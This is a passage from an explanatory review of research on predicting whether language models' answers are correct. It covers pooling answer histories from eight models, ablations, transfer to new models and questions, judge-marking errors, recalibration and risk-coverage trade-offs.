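| Llama3.1-8B | 79.1% → 82.0% | 0.857 → 0.890 | 84.5% → 84.7% | 0.896 → 0.905 |
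| Gemma3-27B | 79.8% → 83.6% | 0.811 → 0.865 | 84.0% → 86.2% | 0.844 → 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% → 83.4% | 0.806 → 0.844 | 83.9% → 86.7% | 0.865 → 0.912 |
| Llama3-70B | 80.4% → 82.2% | 0.803 → 0.849 | 89.0% → 88.4% | 0.800 → 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% → 84.9% | 0.776 → 0.840 | 87.5% → 87.9% | 0.861 → 0.891 |
| Mean | 80.7% → 82.9% | 0.825 → 0.866 | 84.4% → 86.5% | 0.869 → 0.901 |

Pooling improved accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was Llama3-70B on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell by about half a point although AUROC rose.

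A two-point gain is more substantial than it looks when compared with the base rate. For Gemma3-27B on MMLU, the base rate is 78.8%. The single-model predictor beats that by only one point, and the pooled predictor beats it by almost five. Llama3.1-8B answers about 66% of questions correctly. Its single-model predictor is already more than 13 points above the base rate, and pooling adds another three.

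AUROC shows the improvement without this complication. On MMLU, the single-model predictors rank a random wrong answer above a random right one 17.5% of the time on average. The pooled predictor does so 13.4% of the time, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points on TriviaQA, because an accuracy near 82% on about 3,500 test questions has a typical sampling error of 0.6 points. The eight targets also share their test questions, so an unusual set of questions could have favoured the pooled predictor for all eight. But a mean gain of two points on both datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. When Xiao and colleagues retrained single-model predictors with a different random seed, the predictors' accuracy changed by no more than about 0.2 points.

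The number of training updates may account for part of the gap. At a batch size of 16, the pooled predictor gets eight times as many updates as a single-model one. With a batch size of 2, the single-model predictor for Qwen2.5-7B gets about as many updates as the pooled predictor, and its accuracy is 80.3%, closer to the pooled predictor's 81.6%. But it is less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.118 compared with 0.030 for the pooled predictor.

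Pooling barely changed calibration. Mean ECE went from 0.026 to 0.024 on MMLU and stayed between 0.023 and 0.024 on TriviaQA. Both kinds of predictor were already well calibrated at the chosen batch size, so the other models' histories instead improved the predictor's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On MMLU, AUROC rose more for each of the four largest targets than for any of the four smallest. This may be because strong models make fewer mistakes for a predictor to learn from, and the histories of weaker models make up for the shortage. About 2,100 of Gemma's 10,000 training answers are wrong, compared with about 3,400 of Llama3.1-8B's. The pattern doesn't appear on TriviaQA, where the gain was largest for Qwen2.5-32B and second largest for Qwen3-8B.

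### Asking an untrained model, with and without examples

Xiao and colleagues also tried using a history without fine-tuning, by putting past answers into a model's prompt. This is an option for models that are too large or expensive to fine-tune.

They converted every marked answer in the target's training history into an embedding. For each new answer, they retrieved the five most similar examples and copied them into the prompt with their marks. They prompted the model to analyse the new answer first and, if it was still unsure, to consider how the target did on the similar examples. The model then stated its confidence that the answer was right as a percentage.

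The table compares this method with others on MMLU for two targets. The rows for plain stated confidence use the same kind of written analysis but without past examples.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gemma3-27B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 74.1% | 0.219 | 0.807 | 78.9% | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 0.160 | 0.805 | 79.7% | 0.160 | 0.738 |
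| The same with five examples | 74.3% | 0.166 | 0.785 | 79.8% | 0.155 | 0.726 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen3-32B | 78.0% | 0.161 | 0.833 | 80.7% | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| The same with five examples | 81.1% | 0.103 | 0.862 | 83.3% | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Single-model predictor | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Pooled predictor | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The examples helped Qwen3-32B on every measure and for both targets. They didn't help Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy for Llama3.1-8B fell by two points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from examples in this form. On TriviaQA, however, examples raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.855 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.687 to 0.755 for Gemma, so the smaller model could make some use of them, at least for ranking answers.

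When given examples, Qwen3-32B predicted whether Gemma's answers were correct almost as accurately as the pooled predictor did. It was much worse at ranking the answers by how likely they were to be correct, with an AUROC of 0.796 against 0.865, and its ECE was about four times as high. The two would therefore be about equally useful for labeling each answer right or wrong, but the pooled predictor would be better for selecting the half of the answers most likely to be correct.

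The prompting method is also much slower, because the model must read five extra records and write an analysis. It took about 2.6 seconds per answer, or two and a half hours for the MMLU test set, while the pooled predictor took about an eighth of a second per answer, or just over seven minutes in total. According to Xiao and colleagues, a single test run with examples takes more computation than training a single-model predictor.

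The table also shows roughly how much each kind of history helps Qwen3-8B. Without any history, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.738 for Gemma's answers. Fine-tuning on Gemma's own history raised this to 0.811, and adding the other seven histories raised it to 0.865. For Llama3.1-8B, the corresponding figures are 0.805, 0.857 and 0.890. The first increase somewhat overstates the value of the target's history, because fine-tuning also teaches the predictor the task and replaces a written percentage with the probability of "yes".

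The history in a prompt can also be a record of the model's own confidence. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model first plays a game that scores its confidence reports, and a short written summary of how those reports turned out is then placed before later questions. The summary describes a general habit, such as overconfidence, while the examples that Xiao and colleagues retrieve show how the target model did on similar questions. *REHEARSE* reports reductions in ECE of up to 0.727 and increases in AUROC of up to 0.133. The largest ECE reduction requires a starting ECE of at least 0.727, which means the model was almost always confident and mostly wrong. Correcting a general habit would be expected to improve AUROC less than ECE.

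### How this differs from a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually to provide a training signal or to choose the best of several attempts. The pooled predictor also reads a question and a response and returns a number, and it can produce that number in the same way. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) treats reward modelling as next-token prediction, so the score comes from the model's ordinary output, as it does with Xiao and colleagues' "yes".

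A reward model, or a judge that checks answers, normally scores a response without information about which model wrote it, so the same text gets the same score whichever model produced it. The main difference is that the pooled predictor's prompt names the target model, so its prediction can also reflect how reliable that model usually is.

Knowing which model gave an answer could help predict whether it is right, as an invented example shows. Two models give the same answer to a question, in the same words. Model A gets 80% of such questions right and model B gets 50%. A checker finds that the answer has a feature twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Before the check, the odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1 for model A and 1 to 1 for model B. The evidence doubles these odds to 8 to 1 and 2 to 1, or probabilities of 89% and 67%.

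A particular answer is either correct or not, so these probabilities are the best estimates for someone who doesn't know the correct answer and has only the inspection and the author's record to go on. Knowing the author's name helps only when the checker is unsure, and the pooled predictor did fairly well even without it.

A reward model that chooses between several responses to one question only has to rank them correctly, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change its choice. A correctness predictor, however, has to give probabilities that mean the same thing across different questions, because a user may decide to accept any answer rated above 0.9. It can also be trained to make predictions before the target model answers, as an assessor does, while a reward model needs a response to score.

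### The models, the tasks and the marks

All eight targets are open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025. Five of them, like the predictor, belong to the Qwen family. The predictor, Qwen3-8B, gets about three quarters of MMLU right, and some of its success probably comes from its own ability to answer the questions. A much stronger target would make a larger share of its mistakes on questions that the predictor can't answer either.

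MMLU and TriviaQA questions mostly call for a fact or a choice between options, and everything that needs checking is in one short text. But success on a long task may depend on many steps, some of which the model has not yet taken when someone needs the prediction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) finds the same gap in the methods it reviews for training models to give calibrated confidence. These methods deal with single outputs, and none aims to predict whether an agent will eventually complete a long task.

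Another limitation is that a judge model marked the answers, and Xiao and colleagues neither name the judge nor report how often it was wrong. In a different experiment, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared a judge that had the reference answers with a human annotator, using 50 responses from each model for each type of question. The two agreed on 98.0% of the responses to factual questions with a single answer. Grading MMLU should be easier still, since the judge mainly has to identify the chosen option.

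Random errors at that rate would hardly affect the comparison between predictors. If 2% of the marks were wrong at random, a predictor with a true accuracy of 85% would score 83.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 83% would score 81.7%. The gap between them would shrink only from 2.0 points to 1.9.

Systematic errors are more serious, because a predictor can learn them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report

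0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ)

A true accuracy of 50% then appears as 60%, and one of 90% appears as 84%, so weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse. These error rates are for illustration and are probably far higher than those on MMLU, but they show how a judge's marks affect calibration. If a predictor gives each answer in a group a probability of 0.6 and the judge passes 60% of them, its ECE for that group is zero, even though only half the answers are right.

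Having the reference answer reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references mark down correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. A judge's own beliefs can also interfere. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies such failures and holds that a judge should ideally follow the reference it was given.

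Part of the pooled predictor's advantage could come from learning the judge's biases. If the judge too often marked confidently worded answers as correct, a predictor trained on 80,000 marks could learn this better than one trained on 10,000, and it would score higher on the test because the same judge marked it. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because accuracy rises about as much on MMLU, where the judge has little room for error, as on TriviaQA. Human marks for a few hundred test answers would settle the question.

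Xiao and colleagues also applied the method to Spider, in which the target receives a question in ordinary language and a description of a database, and must write a query in SQL, a database language, to retrieve the answer. They built the pooled predictor from six models, leaving out the two largest to save time. They trained it on three quarters of Spider's training questions and tested it on the rest. Instead of using a judge model, they counted a query as correct only if it matched the reference query.

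Matching is more consistent than a judge but can be too strict, because different queries can retrieve the same data. One query might combine two tables where the reference searches one inside the other. A predictor trained on exact matches therefore learns to estimate something narrower than correctness. It can improve its score by recognising queries written like Spider's reference queries, and it will learn to give low probabilities to some queries that work. By contrast, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) counts a query as correct if running it gives the same result as the reference.

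## Why does pooling help, and what does the predictor rely on?

Pooling eight answer histories improved the ranking of right and wrong answers for every target. The predictor may have learned something from the variety of models that no single history contains, or it may just have had more examples to learn from. To see what the predictors use, Xiao and colleagues retrained the predictors with parts of the input removed.

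### Taking inputs away

The experiment covers one target, Llama3.1-8B, on MMLU. The first row of the table shows the score for always predicting "correct". Each later row describes a pair of predictors that Xiao and colleagues trained on that row's input alone.

| Input | Single-model: accuracy | AUROC | Pooled: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 66% | 0.5 | about 66% | 0.5 |
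| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

Giving a predictor the question alone raises AUROC by far the most, because the predictor can use the question's difficulty and the target model's record on similar questions. Accuracy rises by only four points for the single-model predictor and six for the pooled one, because it changes only when a predicted probability crosses one half.

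Xiao and colleagues describe the pooled question-only result as 22% above random because its accuracy is 72% and a coin toss would get 50%. The gain over the target's base rate is about six points. They use the larger figure to argue that a correctness predictor still works when it has almost no information about the right answer, as on extremely difficult mathematics, where a reward model could only guess. But the experiment doesn't test that case, since Qwen3-8B can answer most MMLU questions itself and may use that ability to estimate their difficulty. The AUROC of 0.781 is better evidence that the question alone is informative, though it comes from the same questions.

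Other models' marks can help because a single mark is a noisy measure of a question's difficulty. Suppose models of a certain strength answer a question correctly 60% of the time. One mark is either 1 or 0, and its typical error as an estimate of 0.6 is 0.49. The single-model predictor is trained on only one mark per question. The pooled predictor is trained on eight, and the average of eight independent marks has a typical error of 0.17. The improvement is smaller in practice because real models differ in strength and make some of the same mistakes.

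When the predictor is given the answer letter, it can also compare the target's answer with its own. Its verdict is then right whenever its own answer is right, because a matching letter is correct and any other letter is wrong. A predictor that knew the answers to 75% of the questions would therefore be at least 75% accurate, even if it knew nothing about the target. The single-model predictor reached 74.5% with the letter. Qwen3-8B may be able to use less of its knowledge when predicting than when answering questions, since it must reply "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning. Even so, a score at this level doesn't require much knowledge of Llama3.1-8B.

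This kind of checking works less well on strong targets. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models judged the answers of 15 other models. On mathematics problems, the judges accepted more of the right answers when the problems were easier, and they caught fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Even a judge with 235 billion parameters caught fewer of the stronger models' wrong answers. This fits the results for the untrained Qwen3-8B, whose P(True) ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers much better than those of the stronger Gemma3-27B.

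Including the full response raises accuracy by another 4.7 points for the single-model predictor and 3.1 for the pooled one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, but the full response also contains the target's reasoning. The predictor may use arithmetic errors, conclusions that don't follow, or even the length of the response, which may reflect how difficult the question was for the target. Researchers could measure the effect of phrasing by rewriting every response in the same neutral style, keeping the steps, and retraining the predictor.

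The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. Hedged wording probably appears more often on hard questions, so the question already provides some of the information in the wording. If the experiment had started with the wording and then added the question, the wording would probably have looked more important.

### Where pooling makes the difference

Pooling raises AUROC by 0.046 with the question alone, 0.042 with the answer letter and 0.033 with the full response. It therefore helps even when the predictor is given no answer, and the gain doesn't grow with more input. Pooling may help mainly by giving a better estimate of how hard a question is. The letter and the response would then give the single-model predictor some of the same information, which would narrow the gap.

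Xiao and colleagues put more weight on knowledge of the answers. Adding the letter improved the pooled predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the single-model predictor's by only 4, and they conclude that ways of using knowledge to check answers transfer well between models. But adding the letter raised AUROC by similar amounts, 0.071 for the pooled predictor and 0.075 for the single-model one. The pooled predictor's larger gain in accuracy may therefore come from where its predictions fall relative to one half, not from better checking.

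The errors that remain give some support to their view. With the question alone, pooling reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 26.5% to 21.9%, a cut of about a sixth. With the letter, the share falls from 19.0% to 14.8%, a cut of more than a fifth, and with the full response the cut is slightly larger again. A gain from 0.81 to 0.85 may well be harder to achieve than one from 0.73 to 0.77. So pooling may also improve the checking of answers, but the figures for one target don't show how much.

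### Removing the target's name

The pooled predictor's prompts name the target model, so it could learn a separate profile for each of its eight models. Xiao and colleagues trained another pooled predictor whose prompts omit the name and ask only whether the response answers the question correctly. They did this in the setting with the question and the answer letter, where there is no full response whose style might reveal which model wrote it.

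| Predictor (question and letter) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with the target's name | 78.9% | 0.034 | 0.852 |
| Pooled, without the name | 76.3% | 0.034 | 0.847 |
| Single-model | 74.5% | 0.023 | 0.810 |

Without the name of the model that produced the answer, AUROC falls by only 0.005, and the pooled predictor keeps nearly 90% of its AUROC advantage over the single-model predictor. Most of what it has learned about ranking this target model's answers must therefore apply to the other models too.

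Without the target model's name, accuracy falls by 2.6 points, almost as much as the pooled predictor gains from seeing the full response. Xiao and colleagues list the target's identity as the one input that doesn't contribute meaningfully, which is true for the ranking but not for accuracy. The name probably helps by indicating how strong the target is. Llama3.1-8B is one of the weaker models in the pool, so a predictor that doesn't know which model wrote the answers would tend to overrate them.

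Removing the name can reduce accuracy without changing the ranking. Suppose 13% of the answers belong to a group in which 40% are correct. With the name, the predictor gives each of these answers a 0.45 probability of being correct, so it predicts "wrong" and is right for 60% of them. Without the name, the probability rises to 0.55, so it predicts "correct" and is right for only 40%. Overall accuracy falls by 2.6 points, but if the other probabilities also rise, the order of the answers stays the same.

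This explanation is incomplete, because overrating a target should also worsen calibration, and ECE didn't change. Even without the target's name, the average prediction was within 3.4 percentage points of the target's true success rate, because that gap can't exceed the ECE. The letters may explain this, since a weak model gives more answers that conflict with the predictor's own knowledge, and the predictor can lower its estimates without identifying the model.

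The small effect on AUROC shows that this predictor gained little from the model's name once it had the question and the answer letter. Models may still have many individual strengths and weaknesses. Qwen3-8B may not have learned detailed profiles from one pass through the data, or Llama3.1-8B's profile may be close to the average. Removing the name in the question-only setting would be a more direct test, because a profile should matter most when the predictor has no answer to check.

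A different method also points to signals that many models share. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes on a model's activations to find invented entities, such as people or places, in long texts. The probes also worked when the model read other models' texts, and the paper concludes that they mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text. They may work partly through the same kind of checking that the answer letter makes possible, since the model reading a text can compare its claims with what it learned in training.

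### More models or more examples?

Xiao and colleagues describe the pooled and single-model predictors as having equal data and training time, which is true when the eight single-model predictors are counted together. That comparison is fair for someone who needs predictions for all eight models. On any one target model, however, the pooled predictor has been trained on about 80,000 marked answers and the single-model predictor on only about 10,000.

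Pooling could help because it adds diversity or because it adds volume. Diversity could matter because different models give different answers to the same question. In a single-model history, each question appears with only one marked answer, so the predictor can do fairly well by learning which kinds of question the target model fails. In the pool, the same question may appear with three right answers and five wrong ones, so the predictor has to use the answers to tell the eight examples apart. If volume is the explanation, 80,000 marked answers from the target model alone would have worked just as well.

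The two predictors also differ in the number of training updates, which Xiao and colleagues addressed with a separate experiment on Llama3.1-8B. They trained both predictors until the loss on held-out examples started to rise, a sign that a predictor has begun to memorise its training data.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model, one pass | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
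| Single-model, fully trained | 82.2% | 0.023 | 0.894 |
| Pooled, one pass | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Pooled, fully trained | 84.5% | 0.035 | 0.912 |

The fully trained single-model predictor is about as good as the pooled predictor after one pass. Anyone interested in just one target could thus match the main experiment's pooled performance by training longer on that target's own history. For this target, the pooled predictor leads by 0.033 in AUROC after one pass, but by 0.018 when both are fully trained. Nearly half of its lead in the main comparison therefore came from stopping the single-model predictor too early. The lead in accuracy shrinks less, from 2.8 points to 2.3.

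The remaining lead is probably real. With about 3,500 test answers, the typical sampling error of each AUROC is around 0.005, and both predictors were tested on the same questions. But the experiment rules out only training time as the explanation. Repeating 10,000 examples doesn't add new ones, and a predictor with fewer examples starts to memorise them sooner. The fully trained pooled predictor still had eight times as many different examples, so its lead could be due to volume, diversity or both.

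Xiao and colleagues also trained a predictor on the MMLU and TriviaQA histories together, which roughly doubled the number of examples without adding any models. On MMLU, its AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.898 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.865 to 0.871 for Gemma3-27B. So adding examples can help even without new models, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number of examples and how much from the wider variety of questions.

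Extra examples probably help more when the predictor has more to learn. Pooling barely helped the demand-based assessor of Zhou and colleagues, which only had to relate 19 numbers per question to success. A language model fine-tuned on the full text has far more to learn, so extra examples are more likely to help it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their generic assessor on 43,200 HELM-Lite marks of other models' answers. On familiar kinds of question, it ranked the target's answers slightly worse than an assessor trained on 2,400 marks from the target alone. The results of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this, because their pooled predictor has the target's entire history as well as those of the other seven models. Together, the two experiments suggest that other models' histories are useful alongside the target's own but can't quite replace it.

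Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest that comparing their two collections could show how the variety of models in the pool affects the assessor, because the HELM-Lite models are more varied. But the collections also differ in their questions, the number of training models and the models used for testing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

### How to separate diversity from volume

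A direct test would hold the number of examples fixed and vary only the number of models that produced them. Researchers could ask Llama3.1-8B each question eight times, sampling with some randomness, and compare a predictor trained on those answers with one trained on a single answer from each of eight models. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question to train P(IK), so repeated sampling is practical. A test that needs less compute would shrink the pool instead, by assigning each question at random to one of the eight models and keeping only that model's answer.

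| Training set | Models | Answers per question | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model, as now | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Single-model, resampled | 1 | 8 | 80,000 |
| Pooled, reduced | 8 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Pooled, as now | 8 | 8 | 80,000 |

All four predictors would be tested on the same answers from Llama3.1-8B. If the resampled single-model predictor matched the full pooled one, the volume of training data would explain the advantage. If it performed about as well as the original single-model predictor, the variety of models would be the better explanation. The reduced pool is a harder test of variety, because only about 1,250 of its examples come from the target. For it to match or beat the original single-model predictor, variety would have to make up for the loss of 8,750 answers from the target.

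A better result for the pool could have more than one explanation. A model that is confident in an answer will give the same letter in all eight samples, so the extra examples will differ only in their wording. The pool could then do better because each of its examples contains more new information, which is one form of the diversity explanation. The pool also contains models stronger than Llama3.1-8B. Their answers are right more often, so the predictor may learn more facts from them about the subjects in the test. Repeating the comparison with eight models of similar strength would show whether variety helps without this advantage.

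The training set can also grow by adding new questions instead of repeating the same ones. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) does this for routers, systems that choose which of several models should answer a question. It keeps the same nine models and test questions but expands the training set from 23,000 to 300,000 questions, each with a mark for every model. MMLU is too small for a similar expansion, since the 10,000 training questions are already 70% of those that Xiao and colleagues used, but larger collections would allow it.

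Some studies vary the number of models without testing whether training on more of them improves the predictor. *RouterEval* (2025) gives routers between 3 and 1,000 models to choose from and finds that routing is surprisingly strong only with many candidates, typically 100 to 1,000. But adding candidates raises the best possible score even if the router learns nothing new. If every model independently had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of three models would be right 87.5% of the time, and at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. The router also has to tell more models apart, and *RouterEval* notes that scarce data makes this much harder when there are many candidates.

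*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) comes closer, because it changes the models that supply the training data. It trains a system to correct the confidence of language models that classify texts after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Moving from two models and five datasets to three models and ten datasets made the training data much more representative of unseen tasks. The paper measures this by describing each pairing of a model and a dataset by its average confidence and accuracy, then checking on a two-dimensional map whether the unseen pairings fall among the training ones. Because the numbers of models and datasets increased together, the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Better coverage also doesn't guarantee better predictions.

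The comparison in *SWE-RM* (2025) is closer to the proposed test. SWE-RM is a verifier that scores, without running the code, a software engineering agent's attempt to fix a program. The paper compares versions trained on attempts by the model being judged, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture. Training on the judged model's own attempts sometimes gave the best result on a particular measure, such as choosing the best of several attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, but the mixture gave the best overall balance of AUROC, calibration and ranking. This favours diversity to the extent that the training sets were equal in size.

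The same developers varied where the programming tasks came from. Among single sources, a collection called SWE-rebench gave the best AUROC, and adding tasks from two other collections improved calibration. Variety in the training data can therefore make a verifier's probabilities more accurate without making it better at telling good attempts from bad ones. By contrast, pooling models in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues improved the ranking and left calibration almost unchanged.

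## Does a pooled predictor work on new models and new subjects?

The tests described so far used models whose marked answers were in the pooled predictor's training data, and questions from the same collection. Developers also need predictions for models released later and for subjects the histories don't cover. The predictor works well on the two new models that Xiao and colleagues tried. On a new set of questions it still ranks answers well, but its probabilities are unreliable unless corrected with a small sample of marked answers.

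### New models

Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU predictor to two models outside the pool, Qwen3-32B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They compared the predictor with one trained on each model's own history and with each model's untrained P(True).

| Predictor | Phi-3-mini: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own P(True) | 68.2% | 0.042 | 0.643 | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
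| Single-model | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.853 | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Pooled, target not in pool | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The pooled predictor was trained without any graded answers from Phi-3-mini, yet it ranked that model's answers better than a predictor trained on about 10,000 of them. For Qwen3-32B, the pooled predictor and the one trained on the model's own answers did equally well. Graded answers from other models seem to substitute better for the target model's own here than they did for Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessor, which wasn't given the response as input.

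Training on the target model's own history probably still helps. Pooling raised AUROC on MMLU by at least 0.030 for the eight models in the pool, but by only 0.023 and 0.001 for the two models outside it. Phi-3-mini is the stricter test of the two, because the pool contains no other Phi model but does contain Qwen3-8B, a smaller version of Qwen3-32B.

A pooled predictor can work on an unseen model because most of what the predictor uses, such as the question's difficulty and the predictor's own knowledge of the answer, isn't specific to any model. A familiar model name seems mainly to help the predictor estimate how strong that model is, and the errors and wording in a full response may provide much of the same information. This would explain why the predictor was well calibrated for Phi-3-mini.

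A model with unusual gaps in its knowledge should be harder to predict. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics problems in many languages. It fits a formula that predicts accuracy from features of the model, such as its size, and features of the language. For a language left out of the fit, the formula predicted average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points. The error for a specific model in that language was about 6 points, and some errors were much larger. For example, the formula predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75% on English, but it scored 23%. The language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to particular model-language pairs. A predictor given only the question would have had no information about Apertus's low accuracy, although one given its responses might have detected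 the mistakes.

Models that reason at length may also be harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. As effort rose, the model's success rate went from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on its pre-answer activations fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A predictor that used only the words in the question fell from 0.68 to 0.58. There were fewer failures to learn from at high effort, and success may also have depended more on how the reasoning went. A small neural network using the same activations still reached 0.76, so they retained some information that the linear probe missed.

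Finally, a new model may be much stronger than the predictor, in which case the predictor can check fewer of the model's answers. Qwen3-32B is four times the size of Qwen3-8B, but the experiment doesn't show what happens with a much larger gap.

### New questions

Xiao and colleagues tested transfer to new questions by applying the predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA. The table compares it with other predictors of whether Llama3.1-8B's answers to the same questions are correct.

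| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 82.7% | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Pooled, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |
| Pooled, trained on TriviaQA | 84.7% | 0.029 | 0.905 |
| Pooled, trained on both | 84.9% | 0.046 | 0.910 |

Training the predictor on MMLU improved its ranking of TriviaQA answers from 0.839 to 0.896, which was as good as training it on Llama3.1-8B's own TriviaQA history. But its accuracy barely improved, and its stated probabilities were off by more than 10 percentage points on average.

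A predictor can still rank answers well on new kinds of questions while being poorly calibrated, because the same warning signs can imply different chances of success. A model that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option MMLU questions right, but almost no trivia questions. A predictor that learned on MMLU to give obvious guesses a probability of 0.25 would still correctly rank them last on TriviaQA, but the probability would be far too high. This is only one possible cause of the poor calibration, because ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

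Suppose a predictor sorts new answers into three groups of equal size and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct, but only 70%, 40% and 20% are correct. The groups are in the right order, but the ECE is 0.13. The predictor's overall accuracy is 63%, partly because it calls the answers in the middle group correct when most are wrong.

Post-hoc calibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the predictor. Someone grades a small sample of the new answers, fits a curve from the predictor's scores to the observed frequency of correct answers, and applies it to all later scores. In the example, the curve would change 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.2. The ECE would drop to zero and accuracy would rise to 70%, with no change in AUROC.

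Xiao and colleagues used 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 marked answers, to fit a spline (a smooth curve made of a few joined pieces). The ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.031 and accuracy rose to 84.4%. With those 700 answers, the MMLU predictor did about as well as a single-model predictor trained on 10,000.

Recalibration is much less useful when the questions haven't changed. For pooled predictors trained and tested on TriviaQA, splines reduced ECE by only 0.002 on average across the eight targets. Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to the scores, increased it by 0.013.

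Recalibration can, however, correct a predictor that became overconfident in training. In the batch-size experiment, a batch size of 4 gave slightly higher accuracy than the chosen size of 16, but worse calibration. A spline reduced its ECE from 0.066 to 0.010, lower than the 0.022 that the same method gave at a batch size of 16. Developers who can set aside a few hundred marked answers may therefore not need to give up accuracy for calibration.

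Another remedy is to train on both collections. For Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA, joint training gave the best accuracy and AUROC in the table, but its ECE was worse, at 0.046 compared with 0.029 after training on TriviaQA alone. For Gemma3-27B, AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.892 and ECE hardly changed. On MMLU, joint training improved all three measures for both models.

The joint training result doesn't show that the predictor would transfer to a third subject, because it was tested on the same two collections it had trained on. The MMLU-to-TriviaQA result is better evidence of transfer, but both collections mainly test factual knowledge. A predictor trained on them might do much worse on database queries or long proofs, where it has to check something other than a remembered fact. The assessors that rely on embeddings fell to chance or below on new benchmarks, which is another reason for caution.

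### Deciding when to answer

A user can reduce errors by letting the target answer only when its predicted chance of success is high enough. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the user accepts more answers, starting with those the predictor rates highest.

In the invented example below, two predictors rate the same ten answers, seven of which are right. Each row of marks runs from the predictor's highest-rated answer to its lowest.

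| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A: next answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12.5% | 22% | 30% |
| Predictor B: next answer | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
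| Risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

Predictors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.81. But at a risk limit of 5%, B allows 50% coverage and A only 30%. At a limit of 15%, A allows 80% and B still allows 50%. The order changes because AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict risk limit depends mostly on whether wrong answers appear near the top.

Xiao and colleagues compared such curves for the pooled predictor, a single-model predictor and Llama3-70B's own P(True). At a risk of 5%, the pooled predictor allowed 10.8 percentage points more coverage than the single-model predictor and 30.0 points more than P(True). The paper gives these differences as "10.8%" and "30.0%", which most naturally means percentage points because coverage is itself a percentage of questions. Llama3-70B gets 21.7% of MMLU questions wrong, so reaching a risk of 5% means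 declining many questions, and P(True) ranks the answers too poorly to choose well which ones to decline.

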